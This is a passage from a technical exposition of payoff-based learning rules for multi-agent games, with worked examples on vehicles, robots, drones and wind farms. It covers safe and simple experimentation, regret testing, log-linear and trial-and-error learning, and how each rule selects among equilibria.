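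In the game with M and T, one link is enough, and its direction determines the outcome. If vehicle 2 hears from vehicle 1, then vehicle 1 takes L, vehicle 2 sees that L is taken and takes T instead, and the pair covers 11. If vehicle 1 hears from vehicle 2, then vehicle 2 takes L, vehicle 1 takes M, and they cover 19. With full communication, both outcomes would be equilibria.

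## Learning rules that reach some equilibrium

Once the designer has fixed the payoffs, each player needs a rule for choosing its actions. Two of the simplest rules with a guarantee come from Marden and colleagues, who also ran the 1000-vehicle simulation. In both, a player usually repeats a benchmark action and occasionally tries a random alternative. The rules differ in what makes a player change its benchmark, and this determines which games each rule works for.

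### Safe experimentation

Safe experimentation is for players who all receive the same payoff, such as the system objective. Each player runs these steps:

1. In round 0, play a random action. Make it the benchmark action and record its payoff as the best so far.
2. In each later round, play the benchmark action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, draw one action at random from the full list, with equal probabilities, and play it.
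3. If the payoff is higher than the best so far, make the action just played the benchmark action and record the new best payoff.
4. Return to step 2.

The proof that this finds the optimum is short. Let player i have |Aᵢ| actions. Whatever the current benchmarks are, the players hit a given optimal profile in any round with a probability of at least

(ε/|A₁|)(ε/|A₂|)…(ε/|Aₙ|).

This probability is above zero, so the players eventually play an optimum. The first time they do, they receive a higher payoff than in any earlier round. Because all players receive the same payoff, they all exceed their benchmarks in that round, and each adopts its own part of the optimal profile. No later payoff can be higher, so the benchmarks never change again. From then on, the players play this optimum in each round with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is as close to 1 as desired if ε is small enough.

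For five players with four actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.025⁵, or about one in 102 million per round. A central controller could try all 1,024 joint actions in 1,024 rounds. After finding the optimum, the players repeat it in about 68 per cent of rounds. With ε = 0.01 they would repeat it in 96 per cent, but the bound would fall to one in ten trillion.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the current profile can be improved only if all five players change at once. If one player can raise the payoff alone, the chance that it tries the right action while the others repeat theirs is about 1.8 per cent per round at ε = 0.1.

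Marden and colleagues also allow the exploration rate to shrink over time. The rate must tend to zero, but slowly enough that the players still hit the optimum with probability 1. They suggest εₜ = (1/t)^(1/n) in round t for n players. With five players, the rate is still 6 per cent after a million rounds. The chance of hitting the optimum in round t is then at least 1/(1,024t), and these chances add up to infinity, as the proof requires. But they add up so slowly that the bound on the chance of having missed the optimum takes about 10³⁰⁸ rounds to fall to one half. With the faster schedule εₜ = 1/t, the bound guarantees only a 0.1 per cent chance of ever finding the optimum.

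For a group this small, it is better to start with ε = 1, so that every player acts at random. Each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting the optimum, and the chance of missing it in all of 10,000 rounds is below 0.01 per cent. The designer can then cut ε sharply. With 30 players there are about 10¹⁸ joint actions, too many for this to work.

The rule can fail if the players receive different payoffs. In the earlier game with targets L, M and T (worth 10, 9 and 1) and equal-share payoffs, suppose vehicle 1 starts on L and vehicle 2 on T. Vehicle 2 tries L, receives 5 and moves there. Vehicle 1 now receives 5 and could get 9 on M, but it does not move because 9 is below its record of 10. Both vehicles stay on L for good and cover a value of 10, instead of the 19 they would cover at the only equilibrium.

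### Simple experimentation

Simple experimentation replaces the record with a benchmark payoff that can fall:

1. In round 0, play a random action. Store the action and its payoff as the benchmark action and benchmark payoff.
2. Choose an action as in safe experimentation.
3. Update the benchmarks:
   - After trying a different action that paid more than the benchmark payoff, store the new action and its payoff.
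   - After trying a different action that did not pay more, change nothing.
   - After repeating the benchmark action, keep it and store the payoff just received, whether it is higher or lower than before.
4. Return to step 2.

A player that repeats its benchmark action learns that action's current payoff. If the payoff has changed, another player must have changed its action, so the old benchmark payoff is out of date. A player that tries a different action learns nothing new about its benchmark action, so a poor result gives it no reason to revise the benchmark payoff. In the example above, vehicle 1 would lower its benchmark payoff from 10 to 5 after one ordinary round on L, and would then accept M.

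Marden and colleagues prove that this rule works in every finite weakly acyclic game. For any probability p below 1, if ε is small enough, the players are at a pure Nash equilibrium in every sufficiently late round with a probability of at least p. Their example of a weakly acyclic game has three actions per player:

| | Column plays L | Column plays C | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
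| **Row plays M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (U, R). Players who always switch to their best reply can go round the four cells in the lower left forever. The way out is from (M, C), where the row player can move to U for a small gain of 0.1. Here is one possible run, starting with benchmark actions (M, L) and benchmark payoffs of 1 and 0:

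| Round | Actions played | Payoffs | Benchmark actions afterwards | Benchmark payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, C (column tries C) | 0, 1 | M, C | 0, 1 |
| 2 | U, C (row tries U) | 0.1, 0 | U, C | 0.1, 0 |
| 3 | U, R (column tries R) | 1, 1 | U, R | 1, 1 |
| 4 | M, R (row tries M) | 0, 0 | U, R | 1, 0 |
| 5 | U, R | 1, 1 | U, R | 1, 1 |

In round 4, the row player's failed trial lowers the column player's benchmark payoff, and one ordinary round restores it. In practice, many uneventful rounds would separate the trials. In round 2, the row player was equally likely to try D, which gives a payoff of 1 and leads back into the loop. With ε = 0.01, getting from (M, L) to (U, R) takes about 3,900 rounds on average. Marden and colleagues leave general convergence rates open.

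The proof uses resistance trees. A state consists of the benchmark actions and benchmark payoffs. If the benchmark payoffs are out of date, one round without trials corrects them, at zero resistance. The recurrence classes are therefore the states with up-to-date payoffs, one for each action profile. Three facts about them are enough:

- Leaving any such state requires at least one trial, so it has a resistance of at least 1.
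- From a state that is not an equilibrium, weak acyclicity provides a chain of one-player improvements that ends at an equilibrium. Each step needs one trial and has resistance 1.
- Leaving an equilibrium has a resistance of at least 2. A single trial there cannot pay more than the benchmark, so the player rejects it. The trial can only disturb the others' benchmark payoffs, and an ordinary round undoes this.

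Suppose a tree with the lowest resistance had a non-equilibrium state as its root. Adding the chain of k improvements from that root to an equilibrium raises the resistance by k. Removing the old arrows out of the k states that the chain enters lowers it by at least k + 1, because the arrows from the k − 1 intermediate states each had resistance at least 1 and the arrow from the equilibrium had resistance at least 2. The new tree therefore has lower resistance, which is a contradiction, so every stochastically stable state is an equilibrium.

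### Regret testing

In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) had earlier attempted something harder, a payoff-based rule for every finite two-player game, including games without a pure equilibrium. Under their rule, a player's benchmark is a set of probabilities over its actions, taken from a fine grid and kept for a long block of rounds. In a small share of these rounds, the player chooses an action at random instead. At the end of the block, it compares each action's average payoff in the random rounds with the player's average payoff in the ordinary rounds. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new set of probabilities at random, with a positive chance for every point on the grid. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

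Drawing at random prevents the players from getting stuck in a loop of mutual adjustments. They do not know when they have found an equilibrium, because they cannot see each other's payoffs. An unlucky run of payoffs can make them leave it, but with long blocks this is so rare that they spend most of their time near an equilibrium. Foster and Young prove that, with suitable settings, the players' mixed strategies in any sufficiently late round form an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε.

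Foster and Young's explicit bounds require extremely long blocks. For a game with two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and no action that is close to being always best, the bounds require a tolerance of at most 0.0002, a share of random rounds of at most 0.000013, and blocks of at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. A system that played a billion rounds per second would need about 21 years for one block. The bounds are sufficient conditions, so much shorter blocks may work in a particular game.

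Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extend the rule to almost all games with any number of players. Players occasionally draw new probabilities even when satisfied. In a second version, the blocks lengthen and the tolerances tighten on a fixed schedule, and players mostly search close to their last choice. Their probabilities then converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. A version for players who see only their own payoffs has the same guarantee. This does not contradict Babichenko's impossibility result for pure equilibria, because the players may settle on a mixed equilibrium even if the game has a pure one. For the remaining games, each player adds a small random number to each of its payoffs before play starts, and the players then reach an approximate equilibrium.

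Germano and Lugosi describe the procedure as a kind of exhaustive search. The number of rounds needed for accuracy ε grows like (1/ε)^C, where C is at least proportional to the total number of actions of all players. The players must also start and end their blocks together. Talebi conjectures that the version with the changing schedule would fail if the players lost synchrony, and suggests treating it only as proof that such a rule can exist. Sample experimentation, the third rule of Marden and colleagues, also uses blocks, but its players switch only to actions that did better. Its guarantee covers weakly acyclic games with noisy payoffs.

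### Generalised weak acyclicity

Allowing dissatisfied players to switch to any action also helps when players use single actions instead of probabilities. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, identify the games in which this is enough to reach a pure equilibrium. They call a player satisfied if its action is a best response to the others' current actions. In a satisficing path, satisfied players keep their actions at each step, while any of the others may switch to any action, including a worse one. A game is generalised weakly acyclic if such a path leads from every profile to a pure Nash equilibrium. Every weakly acyclic game has this property, and so does the following game, which is not weakly acyclic:

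| | Column plays L | Column plays C | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays T** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays M** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

One-player improvements from (M, C) cycle through the four cells in the lower right and never reach (T, L). On a satisficing path, the dissatisfied column player can move from C to L even though its payoff drops from 1 to 0. The row player is then dissatisfied as well and can move to T. Under simple experimentation, the column player would reject L, so the players could reach (T, L) only by trying T and L in the same round.

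In one process, satisfied players keep their actions at each revision and all others draw a new one at random. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that this process reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting profile exactly when the game satisfies generalised weak acyclicity. In such a game, the process has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching an equilibrium within a fixed number of revisions from any profile, so the chance of never reaching one is zero. In the game above, it takes 24 revisions on average to reach an equilibrium from any of the four cells in the loop.

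A two-player game has the property if it has a pure equilibrium at which at least one player would lose by any change of action. The property can fail when payoffs are tied. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a game in which neither player would lose by leaving the only pure equilibrium, and no satisficing step leads into that equilibrium from any other profile. With three players, even an equilibrium at which everyone would lose by changing action is not always enough. For larger groups, it is sufficient that the game has such an equilibrium and that, whenever some but not all players are fixed at their part of it, the game among the rest has exactly one pure equilibrium.

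Players who see only payoffs cannot tell directly whether they are satisfied. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore have them hold their benchmarks fixed during long exploration phases, estimate the payoff of every alternative, and revise only at the end of each phase. They prove that if the phases are long enough and trials rare enough, the benchmarks are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem also covers games whose state changes from round to round. They tested the rule on a two-player game with 81 joint policies and one equilibrium, using 300 phases of 30,000 rounds, and the players were at the equilibrium more consistently in later phases.

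*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) proves that if players may mix their actions, every finite game has a satisficing path to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. This does not yet provide a learning rule, because a player that draws its probabilities at random from a continuous range has no chance of drawing exactly the right ones, and Yongacoglu and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether the result holds in general for approximate best responses.

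### Which equilibrium the players reach

The guarantees for simple experimentation, regret testing and satisficing paths do not specify which equilibrium the players reach when a game has several. In Talebi's numerical experiments with a form of regret testing, the players stayed near whichever equilibrium they found first.

The game with L, M and T shows how much coverage simple experimentation can lose in this way. With marginal-contribution payoffs, its two equilibria cover 11 and 19, and two well-timed trials are enough to move the vehicles away from either. For example, at the equilibrium that covers 11, vehicle 1 is on L and vehicle 2 is on T. If vehicle 2 tries L, both receive 0, and vehicle 1 lowers its benchmark payoff from 10 to 0. If vehicle 1 tries M in the next round, it receives 9 and adopts M.

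Each equilibrium has the same number of routes out, with the same probabilities. Every route ends with both vehicles on L or with vehicle 1 on M and vehicle 2 on T. From either of these profiles, the next successful trial is equally likely to lead to each equilibrium. When ε is small, the vehicles therefore spend about half their time at each equilibrium, and the average value covered is about 15. Making ε smaller does not change this.

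If both vehicles instead receive the system objective and use safe experimentation, they reach 19 and keep it as their benchmark. To move from 11 to 19, they must both try their other target in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1.

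## Learning rules that reach the best equilibrium

Simple experimentation leaves the two vehicles at the worse of their equilibria about half the time. A player following it checks only whether a trial's payoff was higher than the benchmark, not by how much. If the probability of switching depends on the size of the payoffs, the players can favour one equilibrium over another. Log-linear learning works this way in potential games and favours the profile with the highest potential. Trial-and-error learning doesn't need a potential, and one version favours the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

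### Log-linear learning

The economist Lawrence Blume studied this rule in 1993. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one player at random. All the others repeat their last action.
2. The chosen player works out what each of its actions would pay against the others' current actions.
3. It plays action x with probability proportional to exp(Uᵢ(x)/τ), where Uᵢ(x) is that payoff and τ is a positive constant called the temperature.

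The player chooses almost at random at a high temperature and almost always plays a best reply at a low one. With ε = exp(−1/τ), the weight of an action is ε^(−Uᵢ(x)). *Path to Stochastic Stability*, a 2018 comparison of such rules, writes the probabilities in terms of the payoff lost relative to the best reply. An action whose payoff is d below the best reply's has a probability of order ε^d, so the resistance of a move is the payoff the player gives up by making it.

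If the game has an exact potential φ, there is a formula for the long-run share of rounds that the players spend at each profile a:

share(a) = exp(φ(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(φ(b)/τ), where the sum runs over all profiles b.

Suppose two profiles a and b differ only in player i's action. The group moves from a to b with probability exp(Uᵢ(b)/τ)/(nZ), where n is the number of players and Z is the sum of exp(Uᵢ/τ) over player i's actions. Z is the same in both directions because the other players do not move. The share of a is proportional to exp(φ(a)/τ), so the flow from a to b is proportional to exp((φ(a) + Uᵢ(b))/τ). The flow back is proportional to exp((φ(b) + Uᵢ(a))/τ). The two flows are equal because φ changes by exactly as much as player i's payoff. All flows therefore cancel in pairs, and the shares stay constant.

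In the game with targets L, M and T and marginal-contribution payoffs, the potential is the value covered. If all values are divided by 10 and ε = 0.01, the temperature is about 0.22. The vehicles then spend about 95 per cent of rounds at the optimum, which covers a value of 19, and about 2 per cent at the equilibrium that covers 11. They cover 18.5 on average, compared with 15 under simple experimentation. If they start at the worse equilibrium, they take about six rounds on average to first reach the better one.

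Log-linear learning maximises the potential, which in the first vehicle game with equal-share payoffs means sending both vehicles to L. With values again divided by 10, they share L in 44 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.01 and in 98 per cent at ε = 10⁻²⁰. Lowering ε therefore reduces the average value covered from 12.2 to 10.1. To maximise the system objective, the rule needs payoffs whose potential is that objective, such as marginal contributions.

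The guarantee weakens when payoffs only roughly fit a potential. Suppose the game has h action profiles and, whenever one player switches action, the change in that player's payoff differs from the change in φ by at most δ. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) proves that the stochastically stable profiles have a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum. With five players and four actions each, h is 1,024, so even with δ = 0.0001 the bound allows a shortfall of 0.41. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds the time that log-linear learning needs to get close to the best equilibrium.

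### Simultaneous moves and limited options

Blume's rule assumes that one player moves at a time, can choose any of its actions, and knows the payoffs its other actions would give. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, relax all three assumptions with slightly different versions of the rule. The formula for the long-run shares no longer holds in general, but the stochastically stable joint actions are still all potential maximisers.

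With marginal-contribution payoffs, the two vehicles can fall into a loop if both revise their actions in every round. When both are on L, each calculates a payoff of 0 for L and 4 for S, so both move to S. There each calculates a payoff of 10 for L, so both move back. They leave the loop if exactly one of them stays on L, giving up 4. Once they have split up, they return to the loop if the vehicle on S moves to L, which also gives up 4. These two events are about equally likely per round, so the vehicles spend about half of their time in the loop however small ε is. They cover 10.5 on average, compared with 14 when they are split between L and S.

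Marden and Shamma's simultaneous version avoids this by having each player revise independently with a probability that shrinks along with ε, so simultaneous revisions become rare compared with single ones.

Limited options cause a different problem. A robot, for example, may be able to move only to a neighbouring position. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, gives a game in which both players always receive the same payoff:

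| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Row plays D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

If the column player can choose freely, it can jump from (U, R) to (U, L) at a loss of 9, after which the row player gains by moving to D. The way back starts with the row player losing 10. Because the loss is smaller on the way to (D, L), log-linear learning favours that profile, which has the highest potential.

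Suppose the column player can move only between neighbouring columns. To get from R to L, it first gives up 9 by moving to M. From M, returning to R would give it a payoff of 9, so choosing L gives up another 9. The path from R to L now has a resistance of 18, while the path back still has 10, so the players favour (U, R).

Binary log-linear learning fixes this. The chosen player draws one of its available alternatives at random and compares only that action with its current one. At M, the column player may draw L and compare 0 with 0, so the second step has zero resistance. The total resistance is 9 again, and the players favour (D, L). Yazıcıoğlu, Egerstedt and Shamma (2015), in *Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems*, state the two conditions for this result. Each player must be able to reach any of its actions from any other through permitted moves, and every permitted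 move must be reversible.

Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues apply binary log-linear learning to robots that move along the links of a network to cover as many nodes as possible. Each robot's payoff is the number of nodes that only it covers. Robots that accept only improvements can get stuck, and in one example the shortfall from the best coverage grows without limit as the network gets larger. Under binary log-linear learning, only the placements with the best coverage are stochastically stable. However, a robot that senses everything within distance d may share nodes with another robot up to 2d away, so it cannot calculate even its current payoff without messages from others. The researchers therefore also design a version in which each robot estimates its payoffs from its own sensors.

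Marden and Shamma treat simultaneous moves and limited options separately. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig and Pavel, 2018) gives a version that handles both at once.

### The payoff-based version

Marden and Shamma also give a version for players who see only their own payoffs. Bhat, Yazıcıoğlu and Aksaray (2019), in *Distributed Path Planning for Executing Cooperative Tasks with Time Windows*, set it out as an algorithm that every player runs at the same time:

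1. Start with any action. Choose ε between 0 and 1 and a positive number m.
2. After a round without a trial, play an action drawn at random from the full list with probability ε^m. Otherwise repeat the current action.
3. After a round with a trial, let u be the payoff in the round before the trial and v the payoff from the trial. Go back to the old action with probability ε^(−u)/(ε^(−u) + ε^(−v)). Otherwise keep the new one.
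4. Return to step 2.

A player remembers only two actions and two payoffs. Unlike in simple experimentation, the player sometimes keeps a trial action that paid less than the previous one. With ε = 0.01, the player keeps an action that paid 0.1 less 39 per cent of the time, and one that paid 0.9 less 1.6 per cent of the time. If m is large enough, the stochastically stable profiles in every finite game with an exact potential are the potential maximisers.

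m has to be large because a player that tries an action cannot tell whether another player tried one in the same round. If both did, each may credit its own trial with a payoff change that the other caused. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Coverage and Power Control in Highly Dynamic and Massive UAV Networks*, prove that m > 2Δ is enough for their drone network, where Δ is the largest change in a player's payoff from its own move.

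Resistance trees show where the 2 comes from. A move by one player has a resistance between m and m + Δ, and a simultaneous move by two players has at least 2m. Suppose a tree with the lowest resistance contained a simultaneous move from profile a to profile b. Let c be the profile after only one of the two players has moved. Replace the arrow from a to b with arrows from a to c and from c to b, and remove the old arrow out of c. The two new arrows add at most 2m + 2Δ, and the two old ones had at least 3m. The total therefore drops if m > 2Δ, which is a contradiction. (If c is the root, or if the route from b to the root passes through c, the arrow from a to c is enough and the total drops as well.)

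Li and colleagues simulated 100 drones that provide a communication network after a disaster, each adjusting its power and altitude one level at a time. The drones' payoffs vary so little that the condition only requires m > 0.028. With m = 0.03 and a temperature of 0.01, each drone tried something new in about 5 per cent of rounds, and together they covered up to 95 per cent of the area. At a temperature of 0.03, they covered up to 80 per cent.

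Learning from payoffs alone takes much longer. Dividing the values by 10 in the game with L, M and T gives Δ = 0.9, so m = 2 is enough. With ε = 0.01, the vehicles again spend about 95 per cent of their time at the optimum. But each tries an action only once in 10,000 rounds, so they take about 62,000 rounds on average to get there from the worse equilibrium, compared with six under Blume's rule.

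Bhat and colleagues tested the payoff-based version on robots that plan a route for each cycle of six time steps. In the first test, a task worth 3 required two robots to be in the same cell at the same time. The researchers shortened each robot's list of routes by removing those with no pause, since a robot can help with a task only while pausing, and those whose pauses all occur in some other route. This cut one robot's list from 555 routes to 69 and the other's from 5,349 to 173. In one run with the short lists, the robots completed the task in 99.89 per cent of cycles after cycle 140,000. With the full lists, they reached the same rate only after 1.2 million cycles. In a larger test, seven robots completed all three tasks in 99.91 per cent of cycles after cycle 1.5 million.

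These runs used m = 1.5 and m = 1.8, far below what the condition m > 2Δ requires. A robot's payoff in the first test could change by 3, so m would have to be above 6. At the ε of 0.007 used in the runs, a robot would then have tried a new route less than once in eight trillion cycles. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the simulations show that a much smaller m can work in particular games, but the guarantee does not cover these runs.

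### Trial-and-error learning

Many games have no exact potential, and in some that do, the potential favours a poor equilibrium. Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning, from 2009, works for any interdependent game with a pure equilibrium. Lecture slides from KTH in Stockholm describe it as a rule in which a drop in payoff triggers a search. Each player has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood. If a player's payoff falls while it repeats its benchmark action, and stays low for a second round, the player becomes discontent and plays at random until it settles on an action. With a small enough ε, the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria can be brought as close to 100% as desired, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibria are played.

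Pradelski and Young change two probabilities in this rule and obtain a theorem that does. They use four moods:

| Mood | Action | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content**, probability 1 − ε | Benchmark action | Become watchful | Stay content | Become hopeful |
| **Content**, probability ε | Random other action | Keep old benchmarks | Keep old benchmarks | Adopt the new action and payoff with probability ε^G(gain) |
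| **Watchful** | Benchmark action | Become discontent | Become content | Become hopeful |
| **Hopeful** | Benchmark action | Become watchful | Become content | Become content and raise the benchmark payoff |

A discontent player ignores its benchmarks and plays a random action each round. If it receives payoff u, it becomes content with probability ε^F(u) and adopts that action and payoff as its benchmarks. Otherwise it stays discontent.

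A player in a watchful or hopeful mood waits for a second round before reacting to a change it did not cause, so one trial by another player does not disturb it for long.

The acceptance functions F and G are decreasing linear functions, F(u) = c − αu and G(x) = d − βx. A higher payoff makes a discontent player more likely to settle, and a larger gain makes a content player more likely to adopt a trial. For n players, F must stay between 0 and 1/(2n), and G between 0 and ½. In Young's original rule, a content player adopted every trial that raised its payoff, and the probability that a discontent player settled did not depend on ε.

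The theorem covers interdependent games. If such a game has a pure equilibrium, then in every stochastically stable state all players are content and play an equilibrium whose total payoff W is the highest of any equilibrium. If it has none, the stochastically stable profiles maximise αW − βS, where S is the largest amount that any player could gain by changing action alone.

The proof compares three kinds of resistance:

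- Leaving an equilibrium has a resistance of exactly 2, because it takes two trials to make anybody change benchmarks.
- Leaving any other profile at which everyone is content has a resistance of 1 + G(S), which is less than 1.5. One trial is enough, if the player adopts it.
- When everyone is discontent, settling on a given profile has a resistance equal to the sum of F(uᵢ) over all players, which is less than ½.

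The first bullet relies on interdependence. A discontent player's random actions can lower another player's payoff for two rounds. That player then becomes discontent and also starts choosing actions at random, and this spreads until everyone is discontent.

The minimum-resistance tree rooted at a given profile is the one rooted at the state in which everyone is discontent, with the arrow out of the profile removed and an arrow from that state to the profile added. The tree therefore has low resistance if the profile is hard to leave and easy to settle on. An equilibrium has a lower-resistance tree than any non-equilibrium profile because the resistance to leaving it is higher by more than ½, while the resistance to settling on it is higher by less than ½. Between two equilibria, only the resistance to settling matters, and this is the sum of F(uᵢ), which is lowest where the total payoff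 is highest.

This also limits what the rule can achieve. In the first vehicle game with equal-share payoffs, it keeps both vehicles on L, because neither split is an equilibrium.

### Why the better equilibrium beats the safer one

Pradelski and Young illustrate the theorem with this game:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Row plays B** | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

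Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria. B gives a higher payoff if the other player also chooses it, but A is safer because its payoff is never below 30. Log-linear learning selects (A, A). A player loses 30 by deviating alone from (A, A) but only 20 by deviating alone from (B, B), so the potential is 10 higher at (A, A).

Under trial-and-error learning, the size of that loss has no effect. Suppose both players are content at (B, B). The row player tries A and receives 30 instead of 50, so it doesn't adopt A. The column player receives 10 and becomes watchful. If the row player tries A again in the next round, the column player becomes discontent. It then plays at random, and if it chooses A twice in a row, the row player receives 10 both times and becomes discontent as well. Leaving (B, B) this way takes two trials, as does the corresponding way out of (A, A).

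Pradelski and Young use F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(x) = 0.5 − 0.01x. At (A, B), the column player could gain 30 by switching to A, and G(30) = 0.2, so the resistance of leaving is 1.2. When both players are discontent, settling on (B, B) has a resistance of 2 × F(50) = 0.10, and settling on (A, A) has 2 × F(40) = 0.12. The complete comparison is:

| State | Cheapest way out | Resistance of leaving | Resistance of settling there | Cheapest tree rooted there |
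|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | Everyone discontent | 2 | 0.12 | 4.52 |
| (B, B) | Everyone discontent | 2 | 0.10 | 4.50 |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | (A, A) | 1.20 | 0.16 | 5.36 |
| Everyone discontent | (B, B) | 0.10 | – | 6.40 |

(B, B) has the lowest total resistance, so it is the only stochastically stable state. From (A, B), the players can reach (A, A) more easily than (B, B), but this does not change the result because they must still leave (A, A) at some point. Under Young's original rule, settling has no resistance, so the two equilibria would tie.

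The margin in favour of (B, B) is only 0.02. Ignoring constant factors, the players spend ε^(−0.02) times as many rounds at (B, B) as at (A, A). This ratio is 1.1 at ε = 0.01 and reaches 10 only at ε = 10⁻⁵⁰. A steeper F raises the margin, but F must stay between 0 and 0.25 for payoffs from 10 to 50, which keeps α below 0.00625 and the margin below 0.125. Near that limit, the ratio reaches 10 at about ε = 10⁻⁸, but leaving an equilibrium takes two trials in quick succession, which happens about once in 10¹⁶ rounds at that ε.

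The bounds on F keep the margin below half the difference in average payoff per player, measured as a share of the payoff range, however many players there are. If two equilibria differ by a tenth of the range, the margin is below 0.05. Pradelski and Young do not regard their bounds as the best possible, and they leave open whether the rule also favours the best equilibrium at larger values of ε, where it would be much faster.

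### Games without an equilibrium

In the game with the four-step loop described earlier, each profile has a total payoff W and a largest possible gain S:

| Profile (row, column) | Payoffs | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 30, 30 | 60 | 10 |
| (A, B) | 0, 40 | 40 | 10 |
| (B, A) | 24, 23 | 47 | 6 |
| (B, B) | 10, 20 | 30 | 3 |

The ratio β/α determines which profile maximises αW − βS. Up to 3.25, the maximiser is (A, A), which has the highest total payoff, even though the column player could gain 10 by switching actions. Between 3.25 and about 5.67, the maximiser is (B, A), and above that it is (B, B), where no player can gain more than 3 by switching. (A, B) is never the maximiser, because (A, A) has the same S and a higher W.

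A designer who cares about total payoff should therefore make F steep and G nearly flat. With a nearly flat G, players adopt actions that offer large and small gains with almost the same probability, so a large gain from deviating does not make a profile much easier to leave.

### The scale of payoffs

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change the equilibria, but it can change which of them the players reach, because the payoffs determine how likely players are to accept an action.

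Suppose two players receive 50 and 20 at one equilibrium, 30 and 35 at another, and nothing at any other profile. The totals are 70 and 65, so the rule favours the first equilibrium. Measuring the second player's payoffs in a unit half as large doubles them to 40 and 70. The totals become 90 and 100, so the rule now favours the second equilibrium. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs does not change which equilibrium the rule favours, because it changes every total by the same amount, but F must still stay within its bounds.

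Engineers therefore have to measure all payoffs in a common unit before running the rule. They can also use the effect deliberately. Pradelski and Young prove a second theorem in which each player i has its own decreasing, possibly nonlinear function Fᵢ. The players then favour the equilibrium with the lowest sum of Fᵢ(uᵢ), so a steeper function gives a player more weight. It is still true that no other equilibrium would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The players may also try new actions at different rates, and the stochastically stable states stay the same if each rate is a fixed multiple of ε.

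### Games whose state changes

In all these games, a given joint action gives the same payoffs in every round. But when robots carry cargo or run on batteries, their joint action also affects what they can do next. Each player then has to judge a joint action by its Q-value, which is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. That value depends on what the players will do later, so it shifts while they are still learning.

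*Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022) combines log-linear learning with value iteration, a standard method that computes long-run values by updating them repeatedly. It covers teams, in which all players receive the same payoff. The players keep their Q-values fixed for an episode of many rounds, use them as the payoffs in log-linear learning, and update them when the episode ends. Because the payoff is common, the Q-value is a potential, so the players mostly choose the joint action with the highest Q-value.

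Suppose two robots can lift a crate only together. Lifting it gives a payoff of 0 now and 10 in the next round, after which they are back where they started. Any other joint action gives 1 and changes nothing. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by 0.9. In the first episode, the robots have no estimate of future values, so lifting together is worth 0 and anything else is worth 1. After the first update, they value holding the crate at 10 and not holding it at 1. Lifting together is now worth 9 and anything else 1.9, so they learn to lift. Over time, the value of starting without a crate rises to about 47, compared with 10 if they never lift.

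It is also an equilibrium for neither robot to lift, because a robot that tries to lift alone gains nothing. Earlier methods for such games adjust actions quickly and value estimates slowly, and they can settle at an inefficient equilibrium like this one even when all players share the same payoff. Logit-Q learning is not payoff-based, because each robot has to observe what the other robot did and needs a Q-value for every joint action in every situation.

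## A learning rule that maximises total payoff

Trial-and-error learning favours equilibria even when another profile has a higher total payoff, as with the two vehicles that share L. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a payoff-based rule that uses only two moods and leads the players to the profile with the highest total payoff W, even if a player could gain by leaving it. The journal version is Marden, Pao and Young (2014), under the same title.

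The rule suits a wind farm. If each turbine's payoff is its own measured output, the total payoff is the farm's total power, which the operator wants to maximise.

### The rule, step by step

All payoffs must be at least 0 and strictly below 1. Each player stores a mood (content or discontent), a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff. The designer chooses the exploration rate ε and a constant c larger than n, the number of players. Every player then repeats these steps:

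1. Choose an action. A content player plays its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise tries one of its other actions, all with equal probability. A discontent player ignores its benchmarks and plays any of its actions with equal probability.
2. Receive a payoff u. A content player whose action and payoff both match its benchmarks changes nothing and returns to step 1.
3. In every other case, store the action just played and the payoff u as the new benchmarks. Be content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.
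4. Return to step 1.

The player checks only whether its payoff is the same as the previous one, not whether it is higher or lower. The size of the payoff matters only in step 3. With ε = 0.01, the probability that a player settles on an action is 63 per cent if the payoff is 0.9, 10 per cent if it is 0.5, and 1.6 per cent if it is 0.1.

As in simple experimentation, the benchmark payoff lets a player notice that somebody else has changed action. Discontent makes the group abandon its current profile. In an interdependent game, discontent spreads until everybody is searching, as it can in trial-and-error learning. Each player then chooses among its actions with equal probability, so every profile comes up equally often and only step 3 favours one profile over another.

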